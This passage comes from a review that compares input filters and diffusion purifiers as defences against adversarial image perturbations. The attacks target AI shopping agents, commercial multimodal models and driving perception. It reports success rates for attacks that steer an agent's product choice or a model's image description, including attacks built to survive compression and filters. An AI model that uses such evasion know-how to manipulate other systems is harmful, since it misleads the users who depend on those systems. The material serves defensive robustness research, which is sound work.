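Some of the perturbations were also optimised to survive the processing that websites apply to uploads, which mattered more than using low frequencies. Without any defence, five low-frequency perturbations together hit their target on 41 of 60 pages, but after shrinking, JPEG compression and enlargement they did so on only 2. The perturbations optimised for web processing still succeeded on 31.

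The main purifier, DC, adds more noise to the regions that most influence the model's output. DC-4 is a fast version that runs its denoiser four times, and DC-4+ adds more noise to the rest of the page. The table shows the percentage of times the agent still picked the right product, and by how many percentage points each filter lowered accuracy on clean pages.

| Filter | Clean accuracy lost | Attacker unaware of the filter | Attacker aware of the filter |
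|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0 | 8.3 |
| Added noise | 3.4 | 39.6 | 12.1 |
| Purifier with one fixed noise level | 4.0 | 85.0 | 50.8 |
| DC-4 | 3.0 | 87.5 | 57.5 |
| DC-4+ | 5.3 | 89.2 | 80.8 |

The purifiers did much better than JPEG and added noise in both settings, and lowered clean accuracy by a similar amount. Two other purifiers, SSNI and DiffCAP, were weaker. On 20 of the pages, accuracy fell from 45% to 30% with SSNI, which estimates how much noise each image needs, and from 25% to 10% with DiffCAP.

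SSNI's estimates may explain its weakness. A strong low-frequency perturbation barely changed the noise level SSNI set, so SSNI added too little noise. Against the unaware attacker, accuracy on all 60 pages was 56.7% with SSNI and 75.0% with a fixed noise level that had the same clean accuracy.

The accuracies measured against the aware attacker are upper limits, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. Their attack ran for only 60 steps. In a check on 20 pages, a longer attack with a restart lowered the fixed-noise purifier's accuracy from 95% to 80%, while DC-4 lost only 2.5 points. A stronger attack might therefore remove much of DC-4+'s apparent advantage. The purifiers' scores are also uncertain by 10 to 13 points either way, because the main test used 60 pages.

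An attacker can get part of the benefit of knowing a filter's exact setting by preparing for a wide range of common settings. In a separate test on photographs containing text, accuracy was 66.9% with JPEG at quality 20 when the attacker had prepared for qualities between 60 and 95. Adding a perturbation prepared for qualities from 10 to 95 reduced this to 57.1%.

### Commercial multimodal models

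Perturbations against commercial models usually have to transfer from open ones. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, tested such transfer on two models each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Their attack, IAU-FOA, alters a picture by up to 16/255 so that five open image encoders represent it similarly to a different picture chosen by the attacker. The attack counts as successful if another language model judges that the commercial model's description of the altered picture matches the chosen picture closely enough.

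They then placed six filters in front of the models. Four were fixed, and the other two, ComDefend and DISCO, were learned filters that rebuild the image. The table shows attack success in per cent, averaged over the six models, for IAU-FOA and two earlier attacks. Each result uses 100 image pairs per model.

| Filter | IAU-FOA | MPCAttack | M-Attack-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5 | 69.0 | 63.8 |
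| JPEG, quality 75 | 80.3 | 64.0 | 55.7 |
| 4-bit rounding | 77.8 | 60.5 | 50.8 |
| Total variation minimisation | 73.7 | 56.7 | 49.5 |
| ComDefend | 61.8 | 39.3 | 37.0 |
| Median, 3 by 3 | 60.5 | 38.2 | 34.3 |
| DISCO | 58.7 | 38.2 | 29.7 |

None of these attacks targeted the filters, yet IAU-FOA still succeeded more than half the time with any of the filters in place. The filters' benefit depended on the attack. DISCO prevented more than half of M-Attack-v2's successes but less than a third of IAU-FOA's. A simple median filter did almost as well as the two learned filters.

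JPEG may help so little here because a perturbation that makes five different encoders represent an image as the same chosen picture probably contains features that many networks use.

The table may also make the filters look more useful than they are. An attack counts as failed if the model no longer describes the attacker's chosen picture, even if its description of the real picture is wrong or vague. Jia and colleagues do not report in this comparison how the filters affected descriptions of clean pictures.

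Open models show a similar pattern. In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), JPEG compression reduced the success rate of M-Attack-v2 on four open models from 77.6% to 58.2%. A newer attack still succeeded 70.1% of the time with the same filter in place.

These results differ sharply from those for *MissClick*, the attack on screen-reading models. Its targeted version succeeded less than 5% of the time after JPEG compression or a light blur. MissClick was optimised on the model it attacked, while the transfer attacks had to work across several models. Perturbations made to transfer may therefore survive filtering better, but the tasks and budgets also differed.

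### Accuracy, delay and tuning

The table compares the overhead of three kinds of filter. The figures come from different tasks, so the comparison is only rough.

| Filter | Clean accuracy lost | Delay | Work for a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 75 | 0.8 and 5.0 points on two screen-reading models | under 1 millisecond for a small picture | choose a quality setting |
| Wiener filter | 0.5 mIoU points on ICNet | two Fourier transforms per frame | attack the new network and refit the filter |
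| DC-4 | 3.0 points on shop pages, 4.0 on photographs with text | 1.05 to 1.41 seconds per run, with 4 to 20 runs | choose the noise level and number of runs |

DC-4's four runs on a shop page take about 4 seconds on a data-centre processor, compared with 46 seconds for a single run of the original version of DC. DC-4's delay may be acceptable for a shopping agent that already takes several seconds per step, but it is far too long for driving, since a car at 50 km/h covers 58 metres in that time.

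Even a generic filter needs testing on each model. Lin and colleagues had to use JPEG quality 60 for one version of the Qwen model and quality 30 for another so that JPEG would reduce clean accuracy no more than DC-4 did.

Image size can matter more than the choice of purifier. Diffusion purifiers usually shrink an image to the size their model was trained on, often 256 by 256 pixels. For photographs containing text, this lowered clean accuracy by 35.7 percentage points because small letters became unreadable. DC-4 lowered it by only 4.0 points when it cleaned the image in overlapping tiles at full size, but this required a vote over 20 runs, which took about 28 seconds. Averaging the scores of four runs increased the drop to 10.8 points.

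Purifying only the product photographs reduced accuracy about as much as purifying the whole page. The agent relies on those photographs, so the attacker targets them, and the purifier damages pixels that the agent needs.

In a car, a filter also competes with other safety measures for computing power. Sämann and colleagues note that the very limited hardware in automated vehicles restricts the use of redundant networks. A slow purifier could take up capacity that a second network or another sensor needs.

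In their 2025 survey *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri rate preprocessing as fast and computationally light but poor at coping with new attacks, and note that adaptive and physical attacks often bypass it. They also score individual defences for use in autonomous systems, giving DiffPure 2 out of 5. The score combines speed, adaptability, ease of interpretation and efficiency, but does not separately measure accuracy under attack. A high score therefore suggests that a defence is practical to install but does not show that it works.

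### Standards and law

Official documents mostly call for developers to address adversarial examples without specifying a filter. Article 15 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists adversarial examples among the attacks that technical measures must address "where appropriate", but it doesn't set an accuracy threshold or prescribe a method.

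The article does not apply directly to cars, although *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) cites automated driving as an example of a high-risk application under the Act. Article 2 leaves motor vehicles mainly to the EU's vehicle-approval laws, and future rules under those laws have to take the Act's requirements into account.

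In Pavlitska and colleagues' comparison of standards, the most detailed guidance for road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800, which covers safety and AI. They date it to 2022, but ISO published it in December 2024. They say it recommends redundancy, robustness testing and more varied training data. They also note that UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles, explicitly covers adversarial weaknesses and requires developers to justify their safety claims.

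Their own risk assessment includes a sticker that makes a network classify a road as empty when there is a vehicle on it. They rate the risk as high because the car could crash and the attack is moderately feasible. They propose adversarial training and robustness to physical attacks as treatments, but do not mention input filtering.

The 2025 NIST taxonomy, which is voluntary US guidance, names adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the main classes of defence with potential against adversarial examples. A filter can form part of randomised smoothing, but ordinary JPEG compression belongs to none of these classes. MITRE ATLAS, a public American catalogue of attacks on AI systems and ways to counter them, does list input restoration as a mitigation. The entry describes preprocessing the input to cancel or reverse adversarial perturbations, but sets no performance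 requirement. Installing a filter may therefore match the entry and still leave the system easy to attack.

### Is a weak layer better than none?

The argument for adding a weak filter is that it makes attacks take more work. An attacker who ignores the filter may fail, and one who accounts for it must identify it and design a new attack. An attacker who can only query the system may need many more queries, each of which gives the operator another chance to notice. JPEG compression also takes little compute, so even modest protection might justify it.

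The opposing view is that a weak filter gives false assurance. JPEG compression reduced the shopping attack's success almost to chance, and a team that stopped testing there could have concluded that its agent was safe. The team might then have left out a spending limit or a request for the user's approval, which could make the system less safe than it would have been without the filter.

Which argument is stronger depends on how often the attacker has to do the extra work. Someone attacking a monitored service has to do it for every query and may lose the account, while someone who designs a sticker to fool a common type of car does it once and can then use the sticker on many roads. The seller in a web shop is closer to the second case, because testing the picture on a local copy of the model alerts nobody.

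Engineers can limit the false assurance by leaving the filter out of the safety argument until it has withstood attacks that take it into account. Until then, they would set spending limits, braking rules and sensor requirements as if the filter were absent. The filter could still stop careless attackers, but that benefit alone would have to justify the loss of accuracy on clean images and the added computing time.
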